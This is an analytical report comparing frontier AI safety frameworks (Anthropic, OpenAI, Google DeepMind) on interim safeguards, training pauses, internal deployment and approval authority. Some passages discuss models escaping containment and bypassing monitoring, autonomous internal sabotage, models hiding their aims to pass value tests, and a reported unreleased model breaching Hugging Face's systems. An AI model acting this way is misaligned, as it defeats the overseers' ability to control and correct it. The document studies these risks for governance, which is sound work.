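OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. In the running example, the developer could not release its model on 12 March with only the pathogen filter unless it showed that the filter was enough.

OpenAI's framework has no separate category of interim measure. The closest equivalent is that the Safety Advisory Group, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, can recommend "alternative deployment conditions" that would reduce the risk enough. These could include a limited release. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against misuse include checking users' identities, limiting how much they can use the model, and starting with a small group before widening access.

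These conditions must meet the same test as any other safeguard. This avoids the puzzle in Anthropic's clause, because a quick measure that sufficiently minimises the risk is itself an adequate safeguard. Under the framework, OpenAI can also address each route to harm through "one or more" of three claims: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The developer in the example might release its model to 200 vetted laboratories in April and to everyone else in June.

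The protection required depends on what "sufficiently" means, and OpenAI gives no number. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the possible harms, evidence on how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose, then decides whether it is "confident". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would be the right test for any dangerous capability. That wording doesn't specify how much protection the High level needs.

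When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it claimed "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. This is partly fair, because OpenAI has improved how it tests safeguards, but better tests don't determine how good the results must be. OpenAI used to test a model's safeguards by switching them on and repeating the capability tests. A model that refuses plain requests will do badly on such tests even if a simple trick gets past the refusals. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately, for instance by having experts try to break it or by measuring how quickly staff repair a known weakness. The change fixed a real mistake, even according to the same critique, which is hostile to much of the framework.

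Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium risk". That rule at least named a risk level, but it was probably less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI took its safeguards into account when it judged the risk, a method it has since abandoned.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance theory, which studies what actions an object makes possible, for whom and in what circumstances. Researchers first applied the theory to physical objects and later to software and policies.

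The team classified passages from the framework by what each does for three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee that oversees them. A passage may demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them. The team also compared the dangers OpenAI tests for with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from more than 1,600 risks in the research literature.

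Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and does not demand evaluation of any. The chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group. The board committee can reverse a decision, but nothing compels it to act, so Coggins and colleagues classify this as a request too. They also conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, because OpenAI removed that label and asks for no extra safeguards below "High".

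The conclusion about Medium models is the weakest, because any framework built on thresholds leaves models below the lowest threshold without extra safeguards. Failing to restrict something also isn't the same as encouraging it. OpenAI said the label had played no part in its actual work.

The claim that OpenAI's framework guarantees nothing also proves less about OpenAI than it seems to, because it rests partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is equally true of Anthropic's old promise to delete weights. If no company can bind itself by publishing a policy, this method cannot distinguish a firm promise from a vague one. Coggins and colleagues examined only OpenAI's framework, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically study how it interacts with regulation, which could give such a document force.

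OpenAI's wording is also firmer in places than the paper's title suggests. It promises that it "will require" a list of security practices for High models, including layered defences and tightly restricted access with multi-factor authentication, though it could break that promise.

The narrower criticism that OpenAI does not promise any particular safeguard against misuse holds up well, and it matters most during a safeguard gap. OpenAI describes its list of safeguards as illustrative and warns readers not to treat it as a "definitive checklist". Its leadership also makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". If OpenAI released a High model with identity checks but no classifiers, an outsider could not show from the framework alone that the company had broken its word.

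### Google DeepMind's rule for mitigations that are not ready

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set evaluation thresholds below critical capability levels as early warnings. If a model reached an evaluation threshold before the right mitigations were ready, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". The aim was that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be deployed at that level without appropriate deployment safeguards.

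Anthropic's clause dealt with a model that had already crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, whereas Google DeepMind meant to prevent that situation. If Google DeepMind had succeeded, it would have needed no interim protection.

The word "or" weakens the rule, because Google DeepMind's only example of an additional protocol was more precise early warning tests. Better tests can show that a model is still below a critical level, which is a good reason to continue, but they don't protect anything. The company also hadn't decided which mitigations were "appropriate". It had described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, but left matching them to the critical levels for later. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, and version 2.0 replaced it in February 2025, so the original rule was in force only briefly.

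The sentence does not appear in version 3.1. Google DeepMind instead relies on its safety case procedure, which an internal governance body must complete before any external release of a model at a critical level. For misuse, the safety case can be based on how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, what protections other public models have, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse.

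This still stops a release until the governance body is satisfied. In the example, the developer would have to keep its model private on 12 March, though it could perhaps give a few trusted testers access. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for such low-risk releases, even if the model has already reached a critical level. The governance body must still find the risk acceptable and have a safety case for a model at that level.

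Google DeepMind has more leeway on security, because it can accept measures that only match those used for similar models. If security is inadequate across the industry, a developer can therefore match it and still call its own security adequate. Anthropic's old clause, by contrast, required interim measures to match the ASL-3 Standard itself.

Google DeepMind defines "acceptable" no more precisely than Anthropic does. It writes that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Requiring a safety case at least means that someone has to write down an argument that others in the company can challenge, but it doesn't establish how low the argument must show the risk to be.

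### Models already on the market

Now suppose the developer had released its model in January. In March, users find a prompting method that makes it much better at planning laboratory work, and new tests show that it is over the threshold. A rule against release doesn't help, because the model has already been released.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set the clearest rules. Anthropic tested existing models as well as new ones. If a released model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the company had to apply equivalent interim measures or withdraw the model. It also had to prepare and rehearse emergency procedures, including restricting access to a deployed model. The current policy contains no general duty to withdraw a model. It requires Anthropic to cover all its public models in each Risk Report and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may also choose to pause deployment.

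OpenAI applies its framework to "any new or updated deployment" that might reach a threshold without adequate safeguards. That covers new features, but it may not cover a model that becomes more dangerous because users have found better prompts. OpenAI watches for such techniques and repeats its tests as needed. If it finds that safeguards are not working, it will review whether they are still sufficient. It can also ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle a fast-moving risk urgently, with an "immediate reaction as needed". None of these passages requires OpenAI to take the model offline. OpenAI doesn't say explicitly whether its promise not to deploy a High model without safeguards also forbids keeping one deployed, though a careful company would naturally read it that way.

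Google DeepMind is in a similar position. It monitors models after release and may update its safeguards or safety case in response. A significant change to the safety case goes back to the governance body, which could presumably end the deployment. The framework does not specify what should happen to the model while the body deliberates.

How much this matters depends on how the model was released. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is a relatively low-stakes danger for models that run on the developer's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably be noticed first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is plausible for many cyber attacks but weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful misuse could be a disaster. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model at all. Anthropic noted in version 2.2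 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its ASL-3 tests might be impossible to pass in that case.

The table compares the current standards with the one Anthropic abandoned.

| Framework | Protection needed for release | Temporary measures during a gap | Test of adequacy | Model already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | ASL-3 safeguards, or interim measures giving the same assurance | Blocked responses, a weaker model for some subjects, more sensitive monitoring, an isolated network for weights | Equal to the ASL-3 Standard; no number or deadline | Withdraw it if interim measures fail; delete the weights if security fails |
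| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company's own plans, which include keeping ASL-3 protections for known weapons | None specified; noteworthy deviations go into a Risk Report | A published judgment on whether benefits justify the risks | Cover it in each Risk Report; pausing is optional in most cases |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No separate category; a limited release must meet the same test | The Safety Advisory Group's confidence, then a decision by the leadership | Review safeguards that are not working; no explicit duty to withdraw |
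| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a safety case at critical levels | None specified; small releases to trusted testers are possible | An internal governance body's judgment of the remaining risk | Monitor it and update the safety case; no explicit duty to withdraw |

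## Training, stored weights and internal use while safeguards are missing

A developer that withholds a model from customers must still decide what to do about the stored weights, its engineers' own use of the model and the training run planned for April. All three companies restrict release sooner and more firmly than they restrict storage, internal use or training. OpenAI, for example, won't release a High-capability model without safeguards against misuse, but it may keep training it if its security controls are good enough.

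The main reason for the difference is that customers can't misuse a model they can't reach. Delaying a release also costs less than pausing a training run, because a pause leaves expensive computers idle and gives competitors time to catch up. And the developer needs access to the model to finish the safeguards, because it has to test its classifiers on the model's real answers.

An unreleased model can still do harm. Someone can steal its weights, or the model itself can cause damage if it has access to tools and networks, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it got into Hugging Face's systems. After that breach, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to be mainly inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the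 evidence about their safety.

Internal use can also bring the next dangerous model closer. If the March model made research 1.5 times as fast, the developer would do 21 weeks' work in the 14-week gap, and the successor would arrive seven weeks early, perhaps before anyone had designed safeguards for it. But engineers could also use the March model to finish the missing safeguards sooner. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. Internal use could therefore shorten the gap or create a new one, depending on which work the developer speeds up.

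In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, and call this a key source of benefits and risks. If they are right, a rule that applies only at release will not cover the period when a company is the only one using its most capable model.

### Anthropic's limit on training until February 2026

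Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a more exact rule on training than OpenAI or Google DeepMind has now. If a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, Anthropic would not train any model with "comparable or greater capabilities". It would monitor new models during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. If a new model became as capable as the first, Anthropic would pause its training until the company had met the standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

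Anthropic compared the two models by effective compute, a measure that counts both the computation used in training and improvements in algorithms. A new model has K times a baseline model's effective compute if it scores as well on relevant tasks, such as coding and science, as the baseline would have with K times as much training computation. Under the policy, a new model was "comparable" once it had at least as much effective compute as the flagged model.

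Suppose the flagged model took 100 units of computation to train. The developer has since improved its algorithms, so each unit in the new run achieves what 1.25 units did before.

| Computation used in the new run | Effective compute relative to the flagged model | What version 2.2 required |
|---|---|---|
| 72 units | 0.9 | Continue, with monitoring |
| 80 units | 1.0 | Pause until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place |
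| 100 units | 1.25 | The run should already have stopped |

A limit on computation alone would have let the run continue to 100 units, and by then the new model would be well ahead of the flagged one. Effective compute avoids this mistake but is harder to measure. Anthropic called measuring it an open research question and wrote that it might switch to another metric.

In the running example, if the April run continues from the March model's weights, it starts at 1.0 and can't begin until the new security is ready on 20 June. If it starts from scratch on 13 April and takes 50 days to catch up, it must pause on 2 June and wait 18 days.

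Now suppose that the developer finishes the security work on 1 May but still expects the classifiers on 20 June. The run that starts from scratch would not have to pause, because Anthropic considered the ASL-3 Security Standard "alone sufficient to continue training". The next full assessment might not be due until the new model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, so a much more capable model could exist before the classifiers for its predecessor were ready.

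The argument for this exception is good if the danger is that customers will misuse the model, because classifiers screen customers' questions and a model in training has no customers. The argument is weaker for automated research. When Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025, it explained that the dangers at its lower research threshold generally involved AI systems carrying out "autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on theft. Protecting the weights from theft does little to stop sabotage by a model that already works inside the company. The footnote on training also does not mention the written argument about misalignment that Anthropic required at this threshold, so the company could have read the footnote as permission to continue training without that argument.

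### What the training limit missed

The pretraining rule stopped Anthropic from training anything as capable as the flagged model, but the capability threshold might be lower than that model's level. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen at 0.8 times the flagged model's effective compute, the rule would still have let Anthropic train several models to 0.9. Each would be dangerous, and a thief would have more sets of weights to steal. Testing should eventually have shown that these models also needed ASL-3 safeguards.

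Fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques also make a model more capable, but Anthropic had no metric for these gains and accounted for them only by elapsed time. A model that stopped at 0.9 in pretraining could overtake the flagged model after better fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the rule covered further fine-tuning of the flagged model itself. The ban on training "comparable or greater" models seems to include it, but the monitoring meant to enforce the ban applied to pretraining.

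The training rule was stricter than the release rule in one respect. Anthropic could release a model with interim measures that gave the same assurance as the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, but training required the ASL-3 Security Standard itself. Storing the flagged model's weights on an isolated network would have let Anthropic keep them, but might not have let it train a bigger model elsewhere in the company.

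Anthropic also promised to develop procedures for stopping training when a model reached a threshold, and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about a possible pause. Telling staff in advance is useful because a research team that has planned its year around a training run is likely to resist an unexpected pause.

Staff could use a model before it was ready for the public. Anthropic's deployment standards covered employees as well as customers, but since version 2.0 the requirements had differed. A system open to everyone had to withstand intensive attacks by testers. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring that gave equivalent assurance. These controls could include vetting users and keeping logs. In the example, the developer might let vetted engineers use the March model in April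 even though its public classifiers were unfinished.

### From a promise to pause to the freedom to pause

Anthropic later described its original policy, from September 2023, as a promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless protections kept the risks acceptably low. This description treats training and release alike, but the detailed rule in version 2.2 let training continue without deployment safeguards and exempted any model less capable than the flagged one. A reader who saw only the summary would have expected Anthropic to pause more often than the rule required.

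Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the pretraining rule. Anthropic defends the omission by arguing that a lone pause may let less careful rivals take the lead and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. This reasoning supports an exception for cases in which a pause would help a reckless rival. It is a weaker reason for dropping the rule altogether, because some pauses, such as the 18-day one in the example, are probably too short to change which company leads the industry.

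The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. Version 3.1 (April 2026) adds that these commitments "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action", such as refraining from training a model. This rules out the misreading that Anthropic will pause only when the conditions about competitors apply, and employees who want a pause can cite it. But Anthropic was already free to stop training its own models, and it described the April 2026 changes as mostly clarifications.

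Under version 3.4, then, the developer in the example could start its April run on time and continue it past the March model's level before the new weight security was finished. In its next Risk Report, it would have to explain why it believed the benefits of going ahead justified the risks.

### What Anthropic must report about internal models

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model but only some internal ones. A report must include an internal model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

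Anthropic's test for whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model does not include the model's ability to help with weapons. If the March model can guide a novice through making a pathogen but is no better than its predecessors at working autonomously, Anthropic would not have to include it in a Risk Report while it remained unreleased. A thief could still take the weights, and that risk could go unreported for as long as Anthropic delays the release, although the rule makes sense if the concern is misuse by customers. Anthropic would presumably protect the weights with the ASL-3 measures it plans to maintain.

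Anthropic must also review any decision it made between reports to start using such a high-risk model internally, discussing how it made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable given what it has learned since. This should discourage careless decisions, because staff know they will have to defend them later, but the review comes too late to stop a bad one.

Anthropic recommends stricter controls on internal use for the industry as a whole, but does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. It says a company that relies heavily on models that could plausibly commit sabotage should be able to make a strong argument that they will not. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, that argument will probably need to draw on restricted access, code review and monitoring of the models' behaviour. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends controls that would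 prevent even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe, partly because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products.

### OpenAI's rules for High models

The first version of OpenAI's framework set one threshold for deployment and another for further training, a separation the blogger thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The current version keeps the distinction, since only Critical models need the full set of safeguards during development.

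For a High model, OpenAI must have "appropriate security controls" during development. Besides the access restrictions described earlier, these include staff on call around the clock to respond to intrusions, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits. Training a High model without these controls would violate the framework, which implies that OpenAI should pause until they are ready. But the framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to pause or delete the weights, as Anthropic's did, and it has no measure like effective compute to determine which other training runs must wait.

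The rules for internal use vary by risk area:

- For biological and chemical capabilities, OpenAI requires security controls, and requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.
- For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.
- For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls.

OpenAI treats cybersecurity differently because a model that is good at hacking might escape the systems meant to contain it. If such a model could also act on its own for long periods, it could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and damage the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

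The short list of safeguards for self-improvement is harder to defend. A High model in this area is in effect an engineering assistant for OpenAI's own researchers, so its internal use matters most. OpenAI acknowledges that this could be the start of an acceleration, and writes that by then it will need to have made significant progress on safety research and security. But the only safeguard it requires at this level is protecting the weights from theft. If the model can also carry out long tasks without direction, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment, which it calls a "potential response" to that ability.

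### What counts as a safeguard against misalignment

Where OpenAI does require these safeguards, it must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of five claims. These are that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably applies human values, that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, that people and monitoring systems will catch dangerous actions in time, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

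The claims about monitoring and access are easier to test than the claims about values. To test monitoring, OpenAI suggests training an agent to be hostile, or having a person pretend to be one, and checking how often the monitors notice. To test containment, it suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past simpler and weaker versions of the real controls, since a model that fails to do so will probably also fail against the real ones.

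A model that hides its aims could do well on tests of its values. OpenAI might accept, as evidence, that earlier deployments showed no significant sign of a problem, but this is poor evidence about a model more capable than its predecessors. Since any one claim can be enough, OpenAI could in principle rely on this evidence alone for some routes to harm.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises OpenAI for emphasizing misalignment during internal deployment, which the old text barely mentioned. But it calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objects that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that they work. OpenAI also does not define "large-scale", so a developer could give the model to fifty engineers, then five hundred, and decide for itself when the requirement began to apply.

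OpenAI's framework covers important agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document from May 2026, also covers some internal deployments, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

In practice, OpenAI has added more controls. OpenAI reports in a post on AI policy that it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates safety measures by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). For internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for external deployment it also protects against misuse. This is better than the April 2025 framework, which allows a model that is High only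 in self-improvement to go into wide internal use without an alignment test.

### OpenAI's instruction to halt development

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" at each of its Critical thresholds. For biological and chemical capabilities and for self-improvement, the halt lasts "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The cybersecurity entry is almost identical but refers to "security controls standards".

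OpenAI's instruction to halt development applies only until the company has "specified" the safeguards. Specifying a safeguard means describing it, which takes much less time than building it. Suppose a model reaches Critical on 12 March, and OpenAI writes the standard by 2 April and finishes building the safeguards on 20 June. If the instruction to halt were the only rule, development could resume after three weeks, 79 days before the safeguards were ready.

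But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI states that Critical models require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". Under this rule, writing the standard is not enough, and the developer in the example must wait until 20 June unless it can make development safe enough sooner. The two rules are consistent if the instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI decides what "sufficient" means, and the general requirement applies after that. This is probably the best reading, because OpenAI repeats the general requirement several times and applies it whether or not it plans to release the model. A company in a hurry could still cite the narrower wording of the instruction to justify resuming once the standard is written.

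OpenAI also doesn't define "further development". If the term covers all training, the company could not train a Critical model to refuse dangerous requests, which would prevent it from building one of the safeguards it needs. Exempting safety work would be sensible, but OpenAI would then have to decide which work counts, because a training run that makes a model more honest might also make it more capable.

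OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that already have. If the April run looked likely to produce another Critical model, OpenAI would need sufficient safeguards for that run too. Anthropic's old pretraining rule was similar but used a measured limit instead of a forecast. A forecast can give an earlier warning, but people can also argue about it for longer.

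OpenAI's later statements mostly treat Critical as a level that requires better safeguards. When OpenAI could not yet rule out Critical capability in Astra, it described its new controls as steps to let "further development of this model" happen safely, though it did pause some training that August. In September, it wrote that the Critical rating "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, so a model that reaches Critical can still be released.

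In its post on AI policy, OpenAI promises to "slow or stop" the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". The promise covers more than the Critical thresholds, but OpenAI has to judge when a risk is unacceptable.

### Google DeepMind's security levels and internal safety cases

Because Google DeepMind's security levels are only recommendations, falling short of them does not by itself oblige the company to stop training. In the example, Google DeepMind would recommend level 2+ for the March model's weights. If the developer had not reached that level, it could still start the April run on time by arguing that its existing security matched what other companies used for similar models.

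The first version of Google DeepMind's framework mentioned a hold on development, but version 3.1 calls only for a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the company's rule that internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve these plans. The council could presumably include a pause in training in a plan, but reaching the threshold does not require one.

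Google DeepMind has a firmer rule for internal use. It originally reviewed safety cases only before external launches. Flynn and colleagues announced with version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 that it would extend these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at the critical levels for AI research. A model that automates research can have most of its effect without leaving the company, so waiting for an external launch to review it made little sense.

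If a model greatly speeds up AI research but is not especially good at hacking, Google DeepMind's extension can require an argument that wide internal use is safe, while OpenAI's framework requires only that the weights be secure. The thresholds don't match exactly, so some models would reach the threshold in one framework but not the other.

The September 2025 extension covers AI research but not the misuse thresholds. A model that can help make a pathogen could therefore go into wide use among Google's staff without such a safety case. Employees are fewer than customers and easier to identify, which reduces the risk, but some may have access to versions with weaker refusals.

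Internal deployment is also hard to separate from training. A developer might use the March model to write practice problems for its successor and grade the answers. This is research work inside the company, which looks like internal deployment, but it is also part of a training run. A developer that called it training could avoid the safety case, even though the model would be well placed to influence its successor.

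### How much remains of the promises to halt

An edition of METR's comparison that covered three policies found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient, and noted that developers might update their policies as they learned more. Conditions for halting development were thus once common in these frameworks, but they differed in strength. Anthropic's later pretraining rule, for instance, named a measurable limit, whereas Google DeepMind's original text let the company choose additional protocols instead of a halt.

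The finding fits the texts in force in December 2026 less well, because Anthropic has dropped its pretraining rule and Google DeepMind has dropped its sentence about putting development on hold. OpenAI still has an explicit instruction to halt, but only at the Critical level.

The model in the running example helps a novice make a known pathogen, so OpenAI would rate it High. None of the current frameworks expressly requires the developer to stop the April run. OpenAI's comes closest, because it requires High security controls during development, which the developer does not have yet.

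| Framework and level | Train further? | Store the weights? | Use the model internally? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2: model needing ASL-3 safeguards | Not to the flagged model's level or beyond until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place | Yes, with that standard or an equivalent interim measure; otherwise delete them | Yes, with access controls and monitoring that give equivalent assurance | Only with the ASL-3 safeguards or equivalent interim measures |
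| Anthropic, version 3.4: weapons and sabotage thresholds | Yes; Anthropic may choose to pause | Yes, under the company's planned protections | Yes; some higher-risk models require a published analysis | Yes, under the company's plans, with a published risk analysis for significantly more capable models |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: automated research | Yes, unless a commitment that depends on competitors requires delay | Yes, under the company's planned protections | Yes, with the same exception; a published analysis if the risks are significantly greater than before | Yes, with the same exception |
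| OpenAI, version 2: High | Yes, with High security controls | Yes, with the same controls | Yes; large-scale use of a High cybersecurity model also needs safeguards against misalignment | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, version 2: Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards; then only with sufficient safeguards | No separate rule or duty to delete; security must be sufficient during development | Only with sufficient safeguards | Only with sufficient safeguards |
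| Google DeepMind, version 3.1: misuse levels | Yes; no automatic halt | Yes; security level 2+ recommended, or other adequate measures | Yes; the 2025 extension of safety cases does not apply | Only with an approved safety case |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1: AI research levels | Yes; no automatic halt | Yes; level 3 or 4 recommended, or other adequate measures | Large-scale use needs a safety case, under the extension announced with version 3.0 | Only with an approved safety case |

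## Who approves going ahead without the full safeguards

Almost every rule described so far depends on someone judging whether a temporary filter, a security control or a limited release is good enough. At Anthropic the chief executive and one colleague normally make that judgment, at OpenAI the chief executive or a deputy does, and at Google DeepMind an internal review body does. Only Anthropic's current policy requires the consent of people outside management, when the company relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

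Suppose the developer's staff don't want to wait until 20 June for the finished classifiers. On 16 March they seek the required approval to release the model on 1 April with the pathogen filter and send laboratory questions to an older model.

### Anthropic's two signatures until February 2026

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on how well the company had protected it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both reports and made the final decision. They could also approve interim measures, so the April proposal would have gone to them.

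Anthropic promised to ask internal teams and outside experts for comments, but mainly to improve its future methods. On high-stakes issues, the two decision-makers would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. A stopgap for a model that can help make a pathogen is surely a high-stakes issue, so they would probably have asked first, though the policy did not guarantee it.

The policy seems to have required both the chief executive and the officer to agree, which gave the officer a formal veto. But the officer was a member of staff, and the policy did not specify who appointed the officer or what happened if the two disagreed. It also allowed either of them to settle an unintended ambiguity. In the earlier example, the filter combined with the weaker model let through fewer attempts in total than the classifiers would, but twice as many disguised ones. If the officer objected to the disguised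 attempts and the chief executive cared only about the total, the chief executive could arguably have called the wording ambiguous and decided alone.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to see the plan for interim measures, but neither had to approve it. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust, so the two executives could interpret the ASL-3 Standard but not rewrite it by themselves.

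Staff who thought the stopgap was too weak could report a breach anonymously, but the report went to the officer who had helped approve the stopgap, unless the report concerned that officer's own conduct. Anthropic has since allowed staff to send reports instead to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, which might reveal a missing signature but would not assess whether the filter was good enough.

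### When Anthropic's board and trust must agree

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has made approval part of its Risk Report process. Internal experts draft a report and colleagues critique it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting development or deployment plans can go ahead. Version 3.0 assigned the critique to "separate internal reviewers", whereas version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic ask for comprehensive internal feedback.

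The board and the trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. But if marginal risk plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", both must explicitly approve the report, so either can block it. This is the strongest approval rule in the three frameworks, but it has two weaknesses.

The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer would probably decide, despite being one of the people whose decision the rule is meant to check. If the report justified the April release mainly by its value to vaccine researchers and mentioned competitors only in passing, two signatures would be enough to approve it.

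It is also unclear when the board and the trust must give their approval, because they approve the Risk Report and not the release. If Anthropic published its last Risk Report on 1 March, the next might not appear until 1 September. If it released a significantly more capable model in April, it would have to publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that analysis. The model could then be on sale for five months before either body voted. The more natural reading is that the release must wait until both approve, but the policy does not state this.

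In version 3.2 (April 2026), Anthropic gave the trust more power over outside reviews. The trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must carry it out, in public or in private. The trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about them. The same update added regular briefings.

Versions 3.3 and 3.4 did not change these powers, but Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that several reviewers may split a report, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes it easier to find people with the right expertise, but it could mean that no outsider judges the whole argument.

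The trust can also declare on its own judgment that the public version of a report omits important information. If the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold, the declaration triggers a full outside review.

An outside review does not stop a release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but does not yet require this. The trust could presumably withhold its approval until the review arrived in a marginal-risk case, but in an ordinary case the reviewers might be criticising a decision the company had already carried out.

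### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

At OpenAI, staff would write a Capabilities Report on the model's abilities and a Safeguards Report on the filter and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group would then recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the plan. OpenAI expects the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The final decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate.

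The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew, so a member who often opposed releases could lose their place within a year. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". In an emergency, this lets the chief executive withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for advice. But it would also let them release the March model on 1 April, before the group had finished examining the filter.

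OpenAI's urgent procedure for fast-moving risks does not change who decides. It speeds up the group's advice but sets no deadline.

The framework is less clear about who approves further training. It describes how the group reviews each deployment but has no separate procedure for approving continued training of a Critical model, so the leadership would presumably decide under its general authority.

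OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports. Under the April 2025 text, the committee cannot reverse a decision itself, but the full board may reverse one or order a different course "where necessary".

The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object in return for several commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. So the committee could now stop the April release itself. OpenAI made this commitment to a public official, so it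 can't remove the power just by rewriting its framework.

The announcement mentions halting releases but not training. The committee oversees practices in both development and deployment, so it might also be able to require a pause in training as a safety measure.

The committee's independence is also limited. It belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board. But according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, objected that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. The other committee members therefore also oversaw the business whose releases they could halt. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the corporation's board. It also agreed that the corporation's directors would consider only its mission,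 not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

That last rule is valuable, but it applies to directors. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can designate someone who is not a director to approve a release.

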